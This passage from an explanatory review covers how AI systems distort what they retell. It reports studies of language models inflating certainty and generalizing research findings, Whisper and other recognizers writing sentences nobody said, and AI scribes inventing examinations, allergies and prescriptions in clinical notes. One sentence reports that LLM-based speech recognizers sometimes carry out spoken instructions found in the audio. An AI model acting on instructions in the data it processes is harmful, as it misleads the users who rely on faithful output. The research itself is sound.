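A summary can also keep a claim but change how certain it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion and define the change for a source and its rewording as follows:

change in certainty = certainty of the rewording − certainty of the source

The rate of distortion is the share of rewordings in which this difference is not zero. In one of the study's examples, a chain of paraphrases about fluid around the lungs begins with "There could be tiny pleural effusions", which becomes "may be present" and finally "are present".

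The researchers used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific ones for *The New York Times* and simplified the medical ones for patients. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without labels showing which was which. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted no change if its two judgments were opposite.

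| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
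| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first four columns of figures show how often certainty changed in either direction. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama lowered it more often in the medical texts. Larger models still changed certainty often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56 percent of the news rewrites, and GPT-5.4 did so in 46 percent.

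The highest figure, 75 percent, includes many small changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences, the rate for news rewriting was between 4 and 16 percent. Certainty is also hard to judge. The 129 people who rated a sample of 240 pairs agreed only weakly with one another, although the judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than the overall rate. Even when only clear changes counted, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

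Shortening explains part of the increase, since removing "the evidence suggests" makes a sentence both shorter and more confident. But several models also raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length, which shortening alone can't explain. Some paraphrases also became more confident without getting shorter. One replaced "We show" with "Our analysis proves" in a claim that a single meal had a lasting impact.

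The problem also appeared when the models paraphrased or summarized 500 whole research abstracts. Between 15 and 25 percent of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are less reliable because the researchers had not checked this version of the judging method against human ratings.

### Does certainty rise or move toward a middle?

These increases can be consistent with the chains in which Gemini made cautious texts about sweeteners more certain and assertive ones less certain. A pull toward one level can produce more increases than decreases if most sources start below that level. Suppose a model moves every text toward 6 on a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, and the sources start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Three become more certain and two less certain, a ratio of 1.5.

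Belem and colleagues' results partly fit this account. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the most cautious scientific sentences and lowered it in 20 to 50 percent of the most confident ones. The researchers argue that the limits of the scale can't explain this imbalance, but it could arise if the middle level that models move toward is near the confident end of the sample. Published research contains many hedges but few phrases as strong as "beyond question". If models tend toward plain statements, they have more room to raise the certainty of ordinary scientific prose than to lower it.

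The medical chains are also compatible with this explanation. Over five paraphrases, the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 made more certain than the original rose from 20 to 40 percent. The share that became less certain stayed nearly flat for all models. Many of the confident X-ray sentences were already plain statements, such as "The right lung is clear", so there was little in them to change. The others could lose their hedges one at a time. In the scientific chains, where hedges were about a third as common, most of the change happened in the first step.

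A pull toward plain statements doesn't explain every result, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about 20 percent of the most confident scientific sentences even more confident. Noise in the judgments may account for some of these cases, but wording such as "proves" is stronger than a plain statement. A better test would have models rewrite the same claim at many levels of certainty, including exaggerated ones, and find the level at which they stop raising the certainty and start lowering it.

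### Findings that become general rules

Summaries of research can also make a finding broader than it was. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles produced by ten models. They looked for three kinds of broadening: a result about particular people becomes a statement about people in general, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes a recommendation.

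One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses and the duration, and turned a comparison in a trial into a general statement about the drug.

Overall, the odds of a general conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. But 80 of the 100 medical abstracts had a restricted conclusion and 20 had a general one, so there were more opportunities to broaden a conclusion than to narrow one. The table divides the published counts for summaries made with a simple request by these totals.

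| Model | Restricted conclusions that became general | General conclusions that became restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 10% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 15% |

Llama and ChatGPT-4o clearly tended to broaden conclusions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed them about equally often. The last column is based on only 20 abstracts, so small differences in it mean little. But the models differ enough to show that the distortion depends on which model writes the summary, even when the sources and the request are the same.

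Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee count are minor. By their definition, a summary broadens the conclusion if it says surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract said it "was associated". Many readers would not notice the difference. Added recommendations matter more. But Peters and Chin-Yee list each kind of change separately for a set of summaries by older models, and recommendations were rare in that set.

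The comparison with human experts shows that summarizing doesn't require such changes. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, had published human-written summaries of 100 of the medical articles, and these were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human-written ones. However, *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have made broader claims.

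### What instructions and settings change

Asking for accuracy had opposite effects in the two studies. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose summaries became more careful. Belem and colleagues used more specific instructions to preserve the meaning and degree of certainty and to avoid hallucination. Together, these reduced distortion from 64 to 42 percent in news rewriting and from 51 to 40 percent in paraphrasing.

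The instruction about certainty also left increases and decreases roughly balanced, so the remaining changes look more like random error, or disagreement about what counts as a change, than a consistent bias. A model can apparently avoid inflating claims, but it may inflate them unless the request mentions certainty. The instruction about inaccuracies may have failed because it didn't define a change of tense or scope as an inaccuracy.

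The studies also conflict on how randomness affects distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a general conclusion were 76 percent lower when models chose words with as little randomness as possible. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word increased distortion, mostly toward greater certainty. Their result would make sense if models give confident wording the highest probability. But the two studies used different models and measured different things, so it isn't clear whether more or less randomness is safer.

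### Grammar corrections that change the argument

Even editing can change what a text claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after an expert commented on them. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised the same drafts with the same comments, under instructions ranging from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

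One student wrote that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. Claude Haiku also removed "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The student had argued against the technology, but the new version suggests that it only needs to be implemented better.

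To measure such changes across all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues compared embeddings of each essay from before and after revision. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved them in a similar direction, even when the models were told to make only minimal edits. The researchers describe this common direction as support for self-driving cars.

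The measure behind this apparent convergence can't separate an essay's argument from its style. When told to make minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. More formal wording could move all the embeddings in the same direction without changing the opinion in any essay. The printed examples show that some opinions did change, but not how many. Counting the essays whose conclusion changed sides after a grammar correction would be more informative.

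In another experiment in the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by those who relied heavily on a chatbot were 69 percent more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people who had no chatbot. The chatbot helped write these essays, so it had no finished source to distort. The result may show what a model tends to write when a person leaves the position open.

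### Does a summarizer supply missing reasons?

Evidence that summarizers fill gaps as Bartlett's participants did is much thinner than evidence that they strengthen claims. It consists mostly of individual examples.

The best example is probably the parents BART invented for Naoki Tsukahara. The altered biography contained a Japanese name and a French career, with nothing to connect them. BART's summary added a Japanese father and a French mother, which would explain both. This is close to rationalization in Bartlett's sense, although BART could have made the nationality error without inventing the parents, and other summaries may have contained no such explanation.

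Claude Haiku's edit of the essay about self-driving cars may also contain an invented reason. The student wrote that gradually introducing the cars would cause "lingering tension". The edited version says that the tension would last until production costs fall, which gives a reason for it to end. But the student may have discussed costs elsewhere in the essay, in which case the model only moved the reason. *AdvSumm* (2025) prints a news summary that adds the "wounding of three others", which the article never mentioned. Reports of violence often include such a detail, but it doesn't explain anything else in the story.

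Confused speech should be a better test because it leaves more to repair. People who talk without preparation abandon sentences, contradict themselves and forget to say why one event led to another. One person retelling a story in broken English repaired it by inventing a marital quarrel. A model might similarly turn a rambling witness's words into a clear account that the witness never gave.

The experiments on names, false claims and certainty can't show whether this happens, because their sources were all coherent written texts. To test it, researchers could take a coherent account with known causes, such as one about a man who missed work because a neighbor had borrowed his shoes. They would remove the reason, scramble some of the sentences and have a model summarize the result. If the summaries often gave illness or traffic as the reason, the model would be filling the gap with a common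 explanation. If they only listed the events, it would be shortening the account. The same method would work for a recording of a medical consultation, where the model could add an invented link between a symptom and a drug to the clinical note.

### Expectations about the world or about the genre

Summarizers may also change texts because they imitate the usual style of news reports and abstracts. A journalist writes "scientists have discovered" where researchers write "our results suggest", and a model trained on many news reports may do the same, regardless of what finding it would predict.

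*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) supports this explanation. It compared a summarizer's word choices with those of models that could not see the article. When such a model predicted the same word, the word probably came from training rather than the article. Many of these words belonged to phrases that were very common in the training summaries.

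Belem and colleagues tested whether the models' beliefs could explain the results instead. They asked each model how strongly it supported or opposed the scientific claims, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of about −0.1). Stylistic conventions would explain the results better, since journalistic phrasing makes all findings sound firmer. They would also explain why X-ray reports, which conventionally express degrees of doubt, changed less than scientific papers.

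But the models, which were supposed to imitate journalism, changed the certainty of findings in 44 to 75 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for human-written news reports of the same findings, by the same measure. The comparison is rough because journalists also had other information and their own editorial aims. The models also changed certainty when asked only to paraphrase a sentence, not to write like a journalist.

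The invented nationalities and the reversed claims depended on what the models expected about the world, not just on house style. If BART had simply learned that news summaries mention where people come from, it could have copied "France" from the biography, but it wrote "Japan" because of the name. Zahraei and colleagues' paired documents had the same style whether their claims were true or false, so style alone can't explain why models reversed the false ones. These errors occurred when the models' expectations were strong. The scientific claims in Belem and colleagues' study were probably much less surprising to the models, which may be why belief made so little difference there.

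Bartlett would not have treated style as a separate explanation, because conventionalization, as he studied it, included a story's form as well as its content. The distinction still matters for predicting errors. If genre causes the rise in certainty, a model that rewrites a confident newspaper story as a cautious research abstract should make the claims less certain. If the model tends toward confident claims regardless of genre, their certainty should rise or stay the same in both genres.

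## What do speech recognizers write that nobody said?

A summary of a meeting or a medical consultation often starts from a speech recognizer's transcript. If the recognizer adds a sentence, the summarizer will treat it as something a person said. Predicting likely words is also more useful to a recognizer than to a summarizer, because a recognizer has to work out each word from the sound, while a summarizer can copy words from its source.

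### How a recognizer chooses between two sentences

Older recognizers used two separate models, as Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) explain in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*. An acoustic model estimates how well the sound fits a sequence of words, and a language model estimates how likely people are to say those words at all. The recognizer then chooses the words W with the highest value of:

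P(audio | W) × P(W)

Here P(audio | W) is the probability of the recorded sound if the speaker said W, and P(W) is the recognizer's prior. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) illustrates the same calculation for a human listener who hears a noisy sentence about a farmers' market.

| Sentence | Fit with the sound | Prior | Product | Final probability |
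|---|---|---|---|---|
| I bought a bear at the farmers' market | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 12% |
| I bought a pear at the farmers' market | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 88% |

The sound fits "bear" slightly better, but "pear" wins because people rarely buy bears. If a clearer recording reduced the fit of "pear" to 0.05, the product for "pear" would be 0.045 and "bear" would win. With this prior, "bear" has to fit the sound more than nine times as well as "pear". The rule usually gives the right answer, but someone who did buy a bear has to say the word very clearly to be transcribed correctly.

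Most recent recognizers are end-to-end systems, in which one neural network directly estimates P(W | audio), the probability of the words given the sound. They don't need a separate language model, but they still learn from transcripts which words tend to follow which. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) calls this knowledge an internal language model. Researchers can estimate it by removing the audio's contribution and checking which words the network still predicts.

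Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many companies still use, works this way. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe the part that writes the text as an "audio-conditional language model". They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and gave it the preceding text to help it resolve unclear sounds. During development, Whisper often wrote a name for the speaker, almost always the wrong one, because many of the training transcripts named the speaker.

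In some of the newest recognizers, a large language model writes the transcript from an encoded version of the sound. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, traced these systems' hallucinations to attention that weighted text too heavily.

Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, measured how much six recognizers depend on the sound of each word. They replaced a word in a recording with silence and compared the probability that the recognizer gave the correct word before and after. Depending on the recognizer, 33 to 49 percent of the single words it had transcribed correctly lost no more than half their probability when silenced. When the recognizers transcribed the edited recordings, they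 still wrote 69 to 96 percent of the words and phrases that depended this little on their own sound.

Neighboring sounds may contain traces of a missing word, so the recognizers didn't necessarily guess these words from context alone. Relying on context didn't make them less accurate overall. Granite Speech 4.1 depended less on the sound of individual words than most of the other five recognizers, yet it had the lowest average error rate.

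### From teeth to a lock

Meylan and colleagues also ran a spoken version of Bartlett's serial reproduction with 266 people. Each participant heard a sentence against background noise and repeated it aloud, and the next participant heard that recording. Chains ran for about 25 steps. One began with "your teeth begin breaking up the food by chewing it". Several people later, this had become "her teeth ended up breaking as the food got hard", and the next person said "her key ended up breaking off into her car". In later versions, the key broke in a door and in a lock, and eventually someone said "the key ended up opening the lock".

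Most of these changes sound like the previous version, and several make an odd sentence more ordinary. Across all the chains, language models generally gave later sentences a higher probability per word, and chains that began with likely and unlikely sentences became more alike in probability. This is good evidence that the sentences became more probable and some evidence that they converged, though in probability rather than subject. Their probability was still rising at the end, so the chains had not settled.

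Part of the drift may come from the experiment's checks, which could have removed unusual sentences more often than ordinary ones. Participants could flag recordings they found hard to understand, and the software used a speech recognizer to check that each recording matched its typed transcript.

The researchers compared eleven language models to see which best captured people's expectations. Models that represent grammatical structure matched the drift slightly better than those that only use short sequences of words. But a large neural network and a simple model that uses the previous four words were about equally good at predicting which words people would change. Given one word that people changed and one they kept, predictions based on either model picked out the changed word about 64 percent of the time, versus 50 percent by chance.

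The participants repeated each sentence immediately, so they probably made most of the changes while listening rather than while remembering. A recognizer has the whole recording available, but this helps it avoid changes less than having the text helps a summarizer, because the recording itself can be ambiguous.

### Sentences written over silence

A speech recognizer should write nothing when a recording contains no speech, but Whisper often writes a fluent sentence. The sound gives no evidence for one sentence over another, so the word patterns the recognizer learned in training largely determine what it writes.

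The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which ran 13,140 short recordings from interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023. The researchers looked for differences between runs and checked them by hand, because invented passages often changed while accurate ones stayed the same. One speaker had said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl in one run, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the other.

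Koenecke and colleagues confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. They judged 38 percent of the invented texts harmful because they contained violence, false associations such as made-up relatives or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as web addresses. In one case, the speech recognizer turned a remark about a boy and an umbrella into a story about someone who killed several people.

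The speech recognizer invented text in about 1.7 percent of the recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, compared with 1.2 percent for other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspected pauses, since people with aphasia were silent for 41 percent of the recorded time, compared with 15 percent for the others. But their statistical estimates only partially support this explanation. Longer pauses and more words both raised the odds of an invention, and people with aphasia paused more but said fewer words per recording (12 compared with 16). By these estimates, their pauses would raise the odds by about 28 percent and their fewer words would lower them by about 20 percent, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Another feature of disordered speech may explain the gap, or part of it may be chance.

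By December 2023, Whisper was inventing text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran these recordings through services from five other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected the recordings because Whisper had failed on them, so the other services could still have invented text on other recordings.

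#### Subtitles or conversation?

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper 301,317 recordings of silence, noise and other sounds without speech. Whisper wrote words for 40.3 percent of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35 percent of these texts, and some of the others were subtitle credits. When the researchers cut a sound to a different length, Whisper often wrote a different phrase.

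Very different sounds produced the same few phrases, which is strong evidence of convergence. But the phrases aren't typical of conversation. People say "okay" to each other far more often than "thanks for watching", yet Whisper wrote "thanks for watching" eleven times as often as "okay". Whisper most likely learned such phrases from online videos, whose subtitles may thank viewers or credit a translator while nobody is speaking. The phrases also vary by language. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) lists the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thanks for watching". These phrases show the influence of training, but not of a schema for the conversation in the recording.

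Other inventions do fit the conversation. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in 4 of 16 conversations. In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much," which fits the topic but not the speaker. The mixing bowl similarly fits a sentence about bread and peanut butter. Koenecke and colleagues probably found more of these passages than stock phrases because their method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

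These additions are some evidence of gap-filling, but only of a weak form, because they don't supply a missing reason. The mixing bowl doesn't explain anything the speaker said, and adding the wife makes the woman's account harder to follow.

#### Newer recognizers and attempted repairs

Recognizers other than Whisper also write words that nobody said. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports a test in which the newer recognizers Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of noise recordings. The paper's own system, which learns to recognize uncertain signals, did so for 4.5 percent.

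Recognizers also invent words while people are talking. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check transcripts of company earnings calls by seven recognizers, including three from Nvidia. Between 21 and 44 percent of each recognizer's transcripts contained inventions. The researchers chose recordings that the recognizers transcribed differently, so the usual rate must be much lower. On average, a recognizer's ten most common inventions made up 55 percent of all its inventions.

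All seven recognizers sometimes invented "question" and "ahead". Both words suit an earnings call, where an operator tells callers to go ahead with their questions, and neither was among the most common texts Whisper produced from noise. The setting may therefore influence even very short inventions. But the recordings were short segments cut from longer calls, so a faint trace of the real word may sometimes have been left at the edge of a segment.

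Recognizers built on large language models also sometimes translate part of what a person says or carry out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down, according to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026).

Several methods reduce the amount of text Whisper invents. One removes stretches without speech before transcription. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjust signals inside the network while it runs. Zolkepli retrained the model.

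| Method | Recordings | Invented text before | Invented text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing silence and noise first (Barański and colleagues) | Speech with added sounds | 21.3% | 0.2% |
| Adjusting internal signals (Aparin and colleagues) | Sounds without speech | 86.9% | 27.3% |
| Retraining (Zolkepli) | Room noise | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Retraining (Zolkepli) | Real recordings without voices | 99.9% | 47.8% |

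The rates cannot be compared between studies because the recordings and settings differed. Zolkepli used only 42 recordings of room noise, so 2.4 percent is a single recording. The 99.9 percent is not a typical rate, because Zolkepli collected recordings on which Whisper had already failed. The fall to 47.8 percent is more informative, and means that almost half of these failures remained after retraining.

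A recognizer can also leave out words that somebody did say. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included many sounds without speech. It wrote words for only 17 percent of the room-noise recordings, but it recovered 41 percent of spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent for the original Whisper. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both sounds without speech and synthetic recordings of its stock phrases, so that it would learn to write "thank you for watching" only when somebody says it. The retrained model recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases. Its error rate on clear English speech rose from 3.5 to 4.1 percent of words.

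### Rare words

Recognizers make far more mistakes on rare words than on common ones. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, tested three recognizers on human-read audiobooks. OWSM missed 1.5 percent of common words and 32.9 percent of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. The other two, a version of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, missed a similar share of the very rare words.

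Familiarity has a large effect here, but expected wording may not be the main cause. Wav2vec 2.0 ran without a language model and still missed 30.3 percent of the very rare words. Many of these were probably hard to spell from their sound. The researchers also counted any difference in spelling as a miss, including "Bessie" for "Bessy".

The replacements aren't always more common words, either. In tests with synthetic speech, OWSM wrote "style" for "stile", a set of steps over a fence. The classical rule predicts such errors because the two words sound the same, so only the prior can separate them. But recognizers also turned "Phoebe" into "fuby", which is less familiar. Borodin and colleagues counted how many words the recognizers missed, but not how often the replacement was more common, so their results don't show whether these errors usually produce more common words.

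Context should help with a word like "stile", but only if the recognizer has learned where the word occurs. *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that recognizers get unknown words wrong partly because they haven't learned this. Users can supply a list of unusual words in advance. In *How to Recognize New Words* (2026), recognizers built on large language models did well with such a list when people read aloud, but less well with other speech. Medical consultations are unscripted, and in a clinical note this kind of error can replace one drug with another.

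### Dialect, hesitation and repetition

A transcript can also make a person's speech more standard than it was. Borodin and colleagues report that all three of their recognizers changed the dialect form "hisself" to "himself". A schema for standard English would predict a change in this direction. The meaning stays the same, but the transcript no longer shows how the person spoke. This is one example, and the study did not measure how often recognizers make such changes.

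The evidence on hesitation is also thin. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) tested Whisper on children reading Dutch aloud. Whisper most often left out short words such as "de" ("the") and "en" ("and"), which children also often repeat by mistake. If a child reads "the the dog" and the transcript contains only one "the", a teacher can't see the mistake. But short words are also easy to miss, so the omissions may not be corrections of the children's speech.

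Whisper sometimes seems to add hesitations. In December 2023, its transcript of a speaker with aphasia contained several "um"s that were not in Koenecke and colleagues' reference transcript. Either Whisper added them or a human transcriber left them out. Many measurements can't detect such changes because researchers exclude hesitations, as Sailor and colleagues did when they chose which words to test.

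If recognizers do tidy speech, they may have learned to do so from subtitles, which often leave out false starts to save space. The tidying would then be a subtitling convention, like "thanks for watching", rather than an error in recognizing the words. In that case, recognizers trained on word-for-word transcripts should keep more repetitions, which would be evidence that the distortion depends on the reteller.

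Training a recognizer to stay silent may make the problem worse. The Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote nothing for 58 percent of recordings in which the same word or sound occurred several times in a row. Zolkepli constructed these recordings, so the model might transcribe natural repetitions better. If it doesn't, a clinician could not use its transcripts to track how often a patient with aphasia repeats words.

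## What goes wrong when software writes the note of a consultation?

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In most scribes, a language model turns a speech recognizer's transcript into a note for the clinician to check and sign. About 40 percent of general practitioners (GPs) in the UK say they have used an AI scribe, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*.

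Clinical notes are a good place to look for schema-driven errors because they have a more fixed form than most texts. A typical note identifies the patient and gives the patient's account, medicines, allergies, physical examination findings, diagnosis and plan. A language model that has learned this form from many notes may fill in a part that the consultation didn't cover, just as people retelling "The War of the Ghosts" supplied reasons that the tale lacked.

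### Three scribes and 142 consultations

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *One note in three*. They had three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, write notes for the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of real UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated visits to US doctors, and 40 were scripts the researchers wrote. Scribes B and C listened to audio. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two versions of each note, for a total of 565 notes across the three scribes.

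The researchers had Claude Opus 5 search every note for errors twelve times. Eleven searches were each for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth was for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 possible errors, and the model rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

In the next stage, adversarial verification, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 tried to prove each candidate wrong. Both received the full note and transcript and were told to reject the candidate if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. Only 618 candidates, about one in ten, survived.

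At least one surviving error appeared in 177 of the notes, or 31.3 percent. Several searches could find the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. The models had rated these 13 as highly important before rejecting them, so they may well have been real errors. Clinicians may also tend to agree when shown a suspected mistake.

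The scribes had no patient records, so they could not look up a name, a sex or the date of the visit. When Fox and colleagues set aside invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8 percent. The rate for a scribe connected to a patient's record could differ, since a record might also prevent other errors, such as a wrong list of medicines. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4 percent for the UK recordings but 13.5 percent for the ten scripts that one researcher wrote without knowing which errors the study was trying to provoke.

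### Which errors make a note more typical?

Fox and colleagues used a program to sort the findings into 17 groups of similar errors, which left 55 findings ungrouped. They classified the groups by type, such as omission or addition, but did not assess whether an error made the note more typical. The judgments about this in the last column of the table are an interpretation, not a result of the study.

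| Error | Findings | Consultations | Fits the usual form of a note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or sex supplied where nobody stated it | 93 | 34 | Yes |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into a date | 44 | 17 | Yes |
| Patient's account written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | Yes |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Yes |
| Vague time of onset given a calendar year | 21 | 2 | Yes |
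| Counseling or negative answers that never occurred | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| Possible treatments recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | Yes |
| Unmeasured or garbled values entered as measurements | 13 | 4 | Yes |
| Urgent warning reduced to routine follow-up | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Allergies or medicines left out or wrong | 111 | 33 | No |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | No |
| Advice about time off work left out | 16 | 8 | No |
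| Details of symptoms invented or reversed | 28 | 12 | Unclear |
| Diabetes test results changed | 21 | 4 | Unclear |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | Unclear |
| Reported swelling or redness recorded as denied | 16 | 4 | Unclear |
| Withdrawn splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | Unclear |

By this classification, 289 of the 618 findings (47 percent) fit the usual form of a note. Without the invented identities and dates, the share is 152 of 481 (32 percent). Another reader could reasonably classify several groups differently, so these figures show only that such errors are a substantial part of the total.

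The telephone consultations are the clearest examples. In one, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note nevertheless has a physical examination section that describes a rash. The description presumably came from the patient, but a later reader would think that a clinician had seen the rash. Fox and colleagues found errors of this kind in ten consultations. They don't know how many of the 142 consultations were by telephone, so they can't calculate a rate.

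In another consultation, the patient still had to book an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's activity) at reception, but the note recorded it as done that day. A choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions. When a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, the note recorded that the patient received this advice in the current consultation. These errors resemble certainty distortion, in which "may" becomes "is". Notes mostly list what clinicians found, did and prescribed, and in each case the scribe turned a possibility or a question into such an entry.

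If the errors were random, a scribe would also sometimes record a completed test as planned, or a clinician's observation as something the patient reported. No group of such errors appears among the 17. This is some evidence that the errors tend in one direction, but it is weaker than it looks, because the researchers searched specifically for plans written as done and histories written as examinations, and only their more general searches could have found the reverse. A fair test would search equally hard for errors in both directions.

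The company's software could also cause these errors without any expectation in the model. If its template always includes a heading for the physical examination, the model may put the description of the rash there because that heading fits best. In that case, the schema is in the template, and removing the heading from notes of telephone calls should remove most of the errors.

### Filling a space with an unlikely answer

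An addition can fit the form of a note even when its content is unusual. In one recording, the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand name for a chemotherapy drug. A schema for notes could explain why the scribe added a name, since notes contain names, but not why it added this one, since hardly any patient is called Gemzar. The scribe may have mistranscribed an unclear sound as a medical word. Scribe C also wrote "a 32-year-old woman" for a patient who gave his name as John Smith. That error is even harder to explain by what is typical.

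Similarly, in a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A clinician who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. If the scribe had filled the gap with the most common answer, it would presumably have written that the patient had no allergies.

In these examples, the scribes completed the form, but not with the most likely content. Bartlett's participants, by contrast, usually added common reasons, and the nationalities that BART invented matched the names.

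When software gets a medicine wrong, it can write either a more expected drug or a less expected one. Cetraben, a cream for dry skin, became cetirizine, a common antihistamine with a similar name, which fits the tendency of speech recognizers to prefer common words. But a patient's ibuprofen for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, even though ibuprofen is more familiar and a more obvious choice for cramps.

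Errors about allergies and medicines were the most common, and most of them depart from the usual form of a clinical note. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but Scribe B's note included a prescription and nothing about allergies. A schema for clinical notes should protect this information, because notes routinely contain it. It should also protect diagnoses, but when a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, Scribe A recorded the advice that followed and left out the diagnosis.

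False denials are harder to classify. One patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness, but Scribe C's note recorded that the patient denied both. The wording is typical, since clinical notes often list symptoms that a patient denies, but the error made the case itself less typical because swelling is expected in an inflamed knee.

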